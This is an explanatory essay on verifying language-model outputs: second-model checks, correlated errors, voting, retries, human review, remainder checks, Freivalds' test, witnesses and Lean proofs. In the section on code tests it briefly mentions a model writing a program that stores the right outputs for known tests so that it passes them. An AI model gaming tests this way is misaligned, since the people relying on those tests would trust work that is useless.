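The best reviewer varied with the type of work. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1. Other models also falsely reported that tools or features mentioned in the work didn't exist, probably because those tools and features weren't in their training data.

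The result has other limitations. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the headline comparison uses the highest count. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

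### Choosing between accuracy and difference

The most accurate available checker may share many errors with the first model, while a more unusual one may be wrong too often. The joint-failure formula helps with this choice. Suppose that the first model is wrong on 150 of 1,000 outputs and that whenever both models are wrong, their answers match. The correlations in the first two rows are Chen's, and the other figures are made up:

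| Checker | Checker's error rate | r | First model's errors exposed | Errors missed | Only the checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run of the same model | 15% | 0.80 | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| Different model, equally accurate | 15% | 0.42 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| Different model, much weaker | 35% | 0.42 | 26 | 124 | 226 |
| Better model, more similar errors | 5% | 0.50 | 104 | 46 | 4 |

If two checkers are equally accurate, the one less correlated with the first model is preferable. But the much weaker model exposes about as few errors as a second run of the first model, and it adds 226 disagreements in which the first model was right. The better model exposes the most errors, even though its correlation with the first model is higher than 0.42, because it makes only 50 errors and so can share at most 50 with the first model.

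If the better model is affordable for every output, it should usually do the work itself. It would leave 50 errors on its own. Comparing it with the original model would reduce the undetected errors only to 46, and somebody would have to examine 108 disagreements. Comparing it instead with a second model that was also wrong on 5 per cent of outputs, with a correlation of 0.42 between their errors, would leave about 22 undetected errors and about 55 disagreements.

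Chen's experiments with voting support putting accuracy first. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When the models were of similar accuracy, a vote among different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than repeated answers from the best one. Weak models harm a vote more than they harm a check for disagreement, because two of them can outvote a good model, while in a check they mainly cause false alarms.

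The best way to compare real candidates is to mark a sample of the first model's outputs on the real task, then count the errors each candidate exposes and the right answers it disputes. The sample has to contain enough errors for a precise estimate. If the first model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 300 outputs will contain about 30 errors, and a checker that exposes half of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The same sample can be used to calculate a reviewer's verifier gain.

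Without marked answers, there is a weaker way to choose between models of similar ability. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together saves space. With $C$ for the compressed size, the distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

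$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If each text compresses to 400 bytes and the two together compress to 500, the distance is 0.25. If together they compress to 780, it is 0.95. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that the texts' lengths and character frequencies would explain.

On all ten sets of test questions, models that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often, but the average correlation was only −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their distance from each other gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than other groups of similar ability. This benefit is large enough to decide between two good candidates, but too small to justify using a much weaker one.

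## What to do when the two results differ

If one model answers 256 and the other 512, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, even when the second model is well chosen. The system can halt without giving an answer, as EDVAC did. The owner can instead run the computation again, take a vote with a third system or refer the case to a person.

Two units are enough if something besides the comparison identifies the bad one. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982) describes the computer that guided the Saturn V rocket, which could keep two copies of its memory. Parity checks and circuits that monitored the memory's currents checked each copy separately. If they found an error in the copy in use, the computer switched to the other one and used it to rewrite the bad copy. A language model's answer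 has no parity digit, so it is harder to choose between two answers.

### Trying again

Retrying usually clears a temporary hardware fault, which is unlikely to occur in the same place twice in a row, as Srikanth, Deng and Conte explain in *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction*. In a long job, the machine can return to a checkpoint, a state it saved before the error, instead of starting again. A permanent fault will still be there on the second attempt.

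With a language model on sound hardware, a retry with a new seed only draws another sample. Suppose a question has one possible wrong answer, the model is right with probability $p$ on each run, and the software draws pairs of answers until two match. A pair matches on the right answer with probability $p^2$ and on the wrong one with probability $(1-p)^2$, and the software discards all other pairs. The final answer is therefore right with probability

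$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

The probability that the agreed result is correct is 98.8 per cent if $p$ is 0.9, but only 30.8 per cent if $p$ is 0.4. In the second case, the retry has replaced a useful warning, the original disagreement, with an agreement that is wrong more than two times in three.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes over a million moves. The system made a separate request for each move and kept sampling until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers and a required lead of two, this is the same as drawing pairs until both answers in a pair agree, because a split pair leaves the lead unchanged. If each sample were right 99 per cent of the time, a required lead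 of three would give about a 34 per cent chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of four about 99 per cent. But each step has to be simple enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

Software can also retry until an answer passes a check. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and the check passes every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 40 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass, so 77 per cent of accepted answers are right, however many attempts they took.

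Extra attempts do worse when questions vary in difficulty, because the questions that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on programs that had to pass a limited set of tests. When they applied a penalty for each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computation was treated as free. For some weak models it was zero. The same limit applies when retries end once a second model agrees, because that model is also an imperfect check.

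Repeating the check on one fixed answer is different from generating new answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows how taking the majority result of independent runs can make a check more reliable, provided the check already separates right answers from wrong ones. When a model acts as judge, somebody has to establish separately that it can do this, since repeated agreement isn't evidence that it can.

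### Two out of three

Von Neumann analysed voting in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. He proposed giving the same information to three identical machines and accepting the majority's result. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, give the usual formula. If each unit works with probability $R$, all three work with probability $R^3$. Exactly two work with probability $3R^2(1-R)$, because any of the three could be the one that fails. The vote therefore succeeds with probability

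$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

| One unit, $R$ | Vote of three |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352 |

Voting prevents most failures when the units are good, but makes failure more likely when they are usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed voting on smaller parts to avoid this problem. They considered a computer with a 37 per cent chance of completing its mission. By the formula, tripling the whole machine would lower that chance to 31 per cent. Dividing it into 60 modules, and tripling and voting on each, would raise it to 95 per cent, because each module is reliable on its own. Meyerson's system voted on every move for the same reason.

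Hard questions correspond to the bottom row, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) confirms that voting often does harm there. Agreement among a few samples is a poor guide to which questions to vote on. In one of Bahuguna's tests, the software accepted the most common of eight answers if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, this used over a third fewer samples than always voting but did not improve accuracy, which was 36.8 per cent compared with 36.9.

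The formula assumes that the units fail independently, but models don't. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) work out a simple case in which some failures affect every sample at once. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the correlation between samples is 0.5, no number of samples can bring the error rate below 5 per cent. They compare this floor with the error rate of one model given unlimited time to think. If the single model's error rate is lower, the money is better spent on longer thinking.

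The formula also assumes a voter that never fails. Von Neumann allowed for one that reverses the result with probability $\varepsilon$. If each machine is wrong with probability $\eta$, the error rate after the vote is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If three machines are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a perfect majority voter reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If the voter itself errs 5 per cent of the time, the rate is 7.5 per cent. If it errs 8 per cent of the time, the rate is 10.4 per cent, which is worse than a single machine. Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voting circuits as well, but Breuer and Carlan point out that some part always remains unprotected.

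For language models, the voter includes the software that extracts and matches their answers. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages on nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the hazard codes. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 90. The vote, which kept each code that a majority reported, failed in 1 of 90, so it was far more reliable than the weakest model but no more reliable than the best.

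That one failure came from the voting rule. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and one of the two remaining models left out a code. The rule required both of those models to report the code, so the software dropped it. With only two answers, the software should have reported the disagreement. It should also report a disagreement when three answers all differ. Srikanth and colleagues note that three units can correct one error and can usually detect two, because two wrong results often differ from each other.

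### When every model is wrong

Voting cannot find the right answer to a question that all the models get wrong, and Chen uses this to derive a cap on the possible gain. If $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, any method that returns one of the models' answers is right on at most $1-\beta$ of the questions. The cap applies to voting and to routing, in which software chooses one model to answer each question.

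Chen gave 330 mathematics questions to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17. That makes $\beta$ about 5.2 per cent and the cap 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent, so even a perfect choice among the 67 answers could add only 11.2 percentage points. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a $\beta$ of 2.3 per cent, so counting the shared failures directly is safer. With only 17 shared failures, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

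A multiple-choice test can make the cap look higher than it would be in ordinary use, because with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess right. When Chen asked 79 hard science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but without the options there were 10 that no model got right.

Getting close to the cap is difficult because the software must identify which model is right. Chen trained a router that scored 90.6 per cent on a mix of easier questions, against 90.1 for the best single model. A language model acting as the router chose that single model every time.

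The cap doesn't limit error detection, because when wrong answers differ, the question can still go to a person, who may find an answer that none of the models gave.

### Asking a person

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and Tunctürk and colleagues recommend treating them as another component with its own failure rate. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives some idea of how large that rate might be. It compared two models' judgements of whether summaries were faithful with the labels that people had given them. In about 9 per cent of cases, the two models agreed with each other but not with the label. Two people then rechecked up to 100 disputed cases from each of two datasets, and agreed with each other on 88 per cent in one and 83 per cent in the other. Disputed cases are harder than average, but so are the cases that a duplicate check refers to a reviewer.

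Referral also takes time. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer took 1,176 minutes to decide which of 1,131 papers might be relevant, or just over a minute each. The reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 on 71 per cent of decisions and with Gemini 3 on 55 per cent. Referring every disagreement would have meant a second look at 29 per cent of the papers with GPT-5.4, or 45 per cent with Gemini 3.

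A person should also review some of the cases where the two results agree. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) treats disagreements between two models as a queue of cases to review, but doesn't consider a case settled just because the models agree.

### Trying out a check before relying on it

The best response depends on figures that the owner can measure in a trial:

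1. Draw a random sample of real inputs. Have people label the right answers before they see what the models wrote, and decide in advance what counts as a match.
2. Run the whole system on the sample, including the software that extracts answers and the rule for a failed request.
3. Count the first system's errors that the check exposes, the false alarms and the false agreements. Keep a separate count of cases in which only the second system is wrong.
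4. Plant known errors in some outputs, leave other copies clean, and see which ones the check flags.
5. Give the flagged cases to the people who will do the job. Record how long they take and how often they settle on a wrong answer.
6. Repeat the trial when a model, a prompt or the mix of inputs changes.

Planted errors are useful because natural ones may be rare. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used them to test AI reviews of scientific papers, with three models judging the results. The judges agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error (correlations of 0.90 to 0.93), but much less on whether complaints about copies without planted errors were justified (0.32 to 0.58). Software can probably count the detections, but people should check the complaints about those copies.

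If the second model answers the question without seeing the first model's answer, an error planted in that answer tests only the comparator and the steps after it. To measure how often the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, the trial has to include mistakes the first model made on its own.

### What each response costs

Suppose a trial covers 1,000 outputs, with these made-up results:

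| Result | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First system wrong, check exposes it | 35 | 35 |
| False agreement | 15 | 0 |
| Only the second system wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Both right, false alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Both right, no alarm | 875 | 0 |

The first system made 50 errors, and the check flagged 110 cases. A reviewer who takes two minutes per case needs 3 hours and 40 minutes, which costs $165 at $45 an hour. Running the second system costs $20. If the owner withholds the flagged answers instead of having them reviewed, each one costs $5 in delay.

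Suppose also that the reviewer fails to correct 7 of the 35 exposed errors and spoils 3 right answers, leaving 25 errors in total. A third system's vote leaves 35 and retrying leaves 40. The extra runs for these two responses cost so little that the table ignores them. The last three columns give the total cost for different costs of an uncorrected error:

| Response | Errors left | $2 per error | $20 per error | $200 per error |
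|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Halt | 15 | $600 | $870 | $3,570 |
| Retry | 40 | $100 | $820 | $8,020 |
| Vote | 35 | $90 | $720 | $7,020 |
| Refer to a person | 25 | $235 | $685 | $5,185 |

When errors cost little, the check is hardly worth having. At $20 an error, referral is slightly cheaper than a vote, though a slower reviewer would make the vote cheaper. At $200, halting is the cheapest, even though 75 of the 110 withheld answers were right. The 15 false agreements remain in every row below the first because the check never flagged them. At $200 each they cost $3,000, so a better second system would be worth more than a better way of settling disagreements.

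### How many cases are enough?

A trial that finds no false agreements doesn't show that there are none. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 cases, this gives a limit of 0.99 per cent. A system that handles 100,000 outputs a month could have almost 1,000 false agreements a month and still pass the trial. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without a false agreement, and lowering it to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. A single false agreement in 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

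These figures are shares of all outputs. To show that the second system repeats fewer than 1 per cent of the first system's errors, the trial needs about 300 of those errors with no false agreement among them. If the first system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that means labelling about 6,000 outputs.

Repeated runs on the same input don't count as separate cases. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs on the hazard pages, which would put its error rate below 3.3 per cent if the runs were independent. But the runs covered only nine chemicals, and with only nine independent cases, the error rate could be as high as 28 per cent.

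When the limit is near 1 per cent, even a few wrong labels can distort the result, so it is worth having two people label each case separately and settle their differences before anyone counts the results.

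## Checking the answer without repeating the work

When two systems disagree, somebody still has to find out which one is right. Testing a single answer directly avoids that problem. If a model gives 89 × 97 as the factorization of 8,633, one multiplication can check it, although finding those factors means trying one divisor after another. Where such a test exists, it usually takes less work than getting an answer from a second system. It is also more reliable, because it catches a mistake no matter how many other systems would have made the same one.

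### Checking a product by its remainders

Casting out nines is an old test for multiplication. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, note that the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi described it in his book on algebra and that German schools used to teach it. To use it, add up the digits of each number, and keep adding until only one digit is left. For 347 × 286 = 99,242, the steps are:

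1. 347 gives 14, which gives 5.
2. 286 gives 16, which gives 7.
3. 5 × 7 is 35, which gives 8.
4. 99,242 gives 26, which also gives 8, so the product passes.

If somebody had written 99,342 instead, the last step would have given 9, and the mismatch would have proved that the product was wrong.

The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainders of two numbers also determine the remainder of their product. UNIVAC's parity digits suited memory better than arithmetic because the parity digits of two numbers did not determine the parity digit of their product.

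A match doesn't prove that the product is right. Swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged, so 99,422 also passes. *Special Topics in Theoretical Arithmetic*, an old textbook, describes a more serious error that the test misses. In long multiplication, 347 × 286 is the sum of 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400. If somebody writes the last line one place too far to the right, it counts as 6,940 and the total is 36,782. The digits of 36,782 also reduce to 8. This slip changes the total by nine times the misplaced number, so the test always misses it.

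Dividing by 11 catches both errors. Since 286 is a multiple of 11, the product must be one too, but 99,422 leaves a remainder of 4 and 36,782 leaves 9. But 11 misses some errors too, and McConnell and colleagues show that picking a prime number at random is better. A prime misses an error only if it divides the difference between the wrong result and the right one. For the misplaced line the difference is 62,460, whose only prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 347. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so a random one would miss this error less than 3 per cent of the time. Their theorem implies that, for numbers of up to about 300 digits, a random prime below about 8.6 billion misses any given error at most once in 1,024 tries.

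Early computer designers also used remainders. In the machine that Bloch, Campbell and Ellis (1948) describe in *The Logical Design of the Raytheon Computer*, every stored word carried a weighted count of its digits, which the machine used to check storage and transfers. *Automatic Computing Machinery* (1948) points out that with the right weights, such a count can also check arithmetic. The weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, repeated along the word, so the count is the same as splitting the binary number into groups of five digits and adding the groups. This is casting out thirty-ones, because 32 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. For example, 37 is 00001 00101, so its groups are 1 and 5 and its count is 6. The count for 70 is 8. Their sum, 107, is 00011 01011, so its count is 3 + 11 = 14, which matches the sum of the two counts, 6 + 8.

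A remainder is much shorter than the number it comes from, so a unit that works only with remainders can be much smaller than a second full adder. The smaller unit has drawbacks, though. *Low-cost duplication for separable error detection in computer arithmetic*, a thesis on such circuits, describes full duplication as simple and strong but often too expensive. It describes arithmetic codes as cheaper, but says they are harder to design and miss some errors.

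### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds applied the same idea to matrices, the grids of numbers used in most of a language model's arithmetic. Suppose a program multiplies matrix $A$ by matrix $B$ and returns $C$. The checker picks a column $r$ of random zeros and ones, calculates $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and compares them. If $C$ is the right product, the two always match.

Take these two matrices and their product:

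$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the program returns 20 and 21 in the top row instead of 19 and 22. With two rows, there are four possible random columns:

| Random column $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Yes |
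| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | No |

Multiplying by the column (1, 1) adds up each row, so the two errors in the top row cancel out. ByteDance's AEGIS also compares sums, and a check of that kind would miss this pair of errors every time. A random column finds the pair half the time.

For any wrong product, the chance of a miss is at most one half. Let $D$ be $AB - C$, the grid of errors. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has an entry that isn't zero, say in row $i$ and column $j$. The test compares $Dr$ with zero, and row $i$ of $Dr$ is

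$$d_{ij}r_j + \text{(terms that don't involve } r_j)$$

Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes this total by $d_{ij}$, whatever the other random digits are. So at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make the total zero, and each value has a probability of one half.

Each repetition of the test with a new random column at least halves the chance of missing a wrong product, so after $k$ rounds that chance is at most $1/2^k$. This bound holds however the program went wrong, because the checker draws fresh random digits each time. Repeated answers from a language model don't give this guarantee, because their errors may be correlated.

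The test is also cheap. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test needs three products of a matrix and a column, or at most 3 million multiplications. Twenty rounds take 60 million, 6 per cent of the original work, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. (With rounded numbers, the checker has to allow for small differences, which weakens the guarantee.)

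### Program checkers and witnesses

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests. Their program checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives the definition. If the program is right on every input, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$, where the user chooses $k$. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must output "buggy" with at least the same probability. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on some others, the checker may output either verdict.

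Duplicate checking meets this definition if the second program is always right, but Kompella and Adleman call such a checker trivial. They require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent on calls to the program under test.

Their own checker is for a calculation used in encryption, which raises a number to a power and takes the remainder. It relies on the rule that $a^b \times a^f = a^{b+f}$. Suppose the program reports that $3^4$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The checker picks another power at random, say 2, and the program reports 2 for $3^2$ and 1 for $3^6$. But 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 rather than 1, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. (The right remainder for $3^4$ is 4.)

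A program that always returned 1 would satisfy this rule, because 1 × 1 is 1. The checker therefore first tests easy cases directly, such as squares, and then uses them to test larger powers. Comparing a model's answers to related questions has the same weakness if nobody checks any of those answers independently.

McConnell and colleagues reasonably object that Blum and Kannan's approach lets checkers be complicated and still assumes they are correct. They prefer a program to return a witness with each answer, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a program that gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can add that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A user can confirm that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The user doesn't need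 to know how the program found the 4 and the 5.

Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after a mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. The published algorithm was correct, but the program sometimes wrongly answered "no", and users had no way to tell. The next version returned a witness for each answer, which at first made it much slower on large networks.

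### Acceptance tests with a fallback

A failed test shows that an answer is wrong but doesn't supply a better one. Brian Randell's group at Newcastle dealt with this in the 1970s by combining a test with a spare program, in an arrangement called a recovery block. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace the idea to a paper of 1975. *Backward error recovery*, a set of lecture slides, gives the steps:

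1. The system saves the values that the program might change.
2. It runs the main program and applies an acceptance test to the result.
3. If the result passes, the system moves on.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved values and runs an alternative program, whose result has to pass the same test.
5. If no alternative passes, the system reports an error.

The same arrangement works for a model that reads invoices. Suppose the lines are $40, $25 and $35 and the printed total is $100. If the model reads the second line as $26, the lines add up to $101 and the result fails the test. The software then discards the result and tries another model or passes the invoice to a person. The test would miss a misread supplier name, or two misread lines whose errors cancel out.

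N-version programming can use much the same comparator for many tasks, but as Avižienis points out, an acceptance test has to be written for each task. It is easy to write a test that is too weak. For a program that sorts a list, the obvious test is whether the output is in order, but if the input is 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 2 passes. Comparing the sums of the input and output would catch that mistake, though not an output of 2, 2, 2.

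Restoring the earlier state is harder when programs affect each other. Randell and Xu recall the "domino effect", in which one error can leave interacting processes with no usable state to return to. AI agents face a simpler version of the problem, because software can restore a changed file but can't unsend an email. The test therefore has to come before any step that can't be undone.

### Code, calculations and citations

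Tests are the usual check on code written by a model. A tester runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know which model wrote the code.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is right. The worst AI program in Ron and colleagues' 2026 experiment had passed 200 tests, yet it failed on 1.0469 per cent of the later inputs. If the 200 tests were as varied as those inputs, a program this bad had a chance of

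$$(1 - 0.010469)^{200} \approx 0.12$$

of passing them all. A program with the average rate of 387 failures in a million would pass about 93 per cent of the time. Two hundred tests are therefore enough to reject most very bad programs but few of the slightly faulty ones.

Choosing the tests well can help more than adding random ones. A test on 1900 would expose the error in the leap-year program that lacks the rule about centuries, but no test between 1901 and 2099 would. Keeping some tests hidden from the model is also safer, because a program that stored the right outputs for 200 known tests would pass them all and be useless for anything else. If a model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the task in the same way both times.

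A calculation in a model's answer is usually easy to test. Ordinary software can redo the arithmetic or substitute a proposed solution back into its equation. If a model's answer to $3x + 4 = 25$ is $x = 7$, the left side becomes $21 + 4 = 25$, so the solution is correct. These checks catch calculation mistakes but not a wrong choice of equation. The falling-object program whose formula lacked the factor of one half would pass any check of its multiplications.

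Citations take more work to check, because the checker has to confirm that the source exists, contains the quotation or figure, and supports the claim. Software can do much of the first two steps with a search, but the third requires reading. Suppose a model cites a paper by Eckhardt and Lee as proof that reliable aircraft software needs 17 versions. The paper exists and contains the number 17, so the citation would pass a search. But the number comes from a hypothetical example about one target failure rate, which the checker would discover only by reading the passage.

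### Why a proof checker can ignore the model's randomness

Mathematical proofs in Lean get the strongest test of any common AI output. A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. The proof is a witness in McConnell's sense because anyone can check it, even if nobody understands how the model found it.

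In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved problem 728 in Bloom's collection of Erdős problems, and Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean. The problem concerns factorials, where $n!$ means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The question is whether $a!\,b!$ can divide $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ infinitely often when $a+b$ exceeds $n$ by more than a chosen multiple of $\log n$, and the proof shows that it can.

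Another run of the same models, with different random draws, might have produced a different proof, a faulty one or none at all. This doesn't affect the check, because the checker takes only the finished proof as input. The kernel makes no random choices, so the same file gets the same verdict each time. Two different valid proofs would both pass, so harmless variation causes no false alarms.

A reliable checker also makes retrying safe. If the checker rejects every invalid proof, a model can fail 999 times in 1,000 and any proof the checker accepts will still be valid. The failed attempts only use computing time.

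This still depends on the kernel having no bugs and on somebody checking what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. A single command lists the axioms a proof uses and shows whether it relies on "sorry".

Checking that the formal statement is the right one takes human judgement. The original wording of problem 728, read literally, allows $a$ to equal $n$. Both expressions are then $n!\,b!$, so one trivially divides the other, and a Lean proof of that version would be valid but worthless. Somebody had to notice this loophole and decide what Erdős had probably meant. The two systems proved a version that rules it out, because $a$ and $b$ must stay below $n$ by a fixed proportion.

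Formal proofs about software have the same weakness. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a useless program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

### Answers with no such test

Even a precisely stated answer may be only partly checkable. Suppose someone uses a model to find the shortest delivery route through 50 towns. Software can quickly confirm that the model's route visits every town and add up its length. Confirming that no shorter route exists may take about as much work as finding the shortest one, unless the model's output includes a proof.

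Summaries are harder to check because their worst faults may be omissions. A model might summarise a 200-page contract in two pages, with every figure and quotation correct, and leave out the clause that lets the other party cancel without notice. Checking each statement in the summary against the contract would find nothing wrong. Somebody has to read the contract to find the missing clause, or at least ask a second model to look for important terms.

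With advice, it may not be clear what a right answer would be. If a model recommends taking a job, a checker can confirm the salary, the length of the commute and the tax calculation. It can't test whether the person would be happier there, and the outcome won't show this either, because nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

Most long answers mix these kinds of statement, so it makes sense to separate them before choosing how to check them. In a report on whether to buy a company, software can redo the sums and run any code, and a reader can look up the citations. A second model or a human expert can then concentrate on the judgements, such as whether the company's customers are likely to stay.
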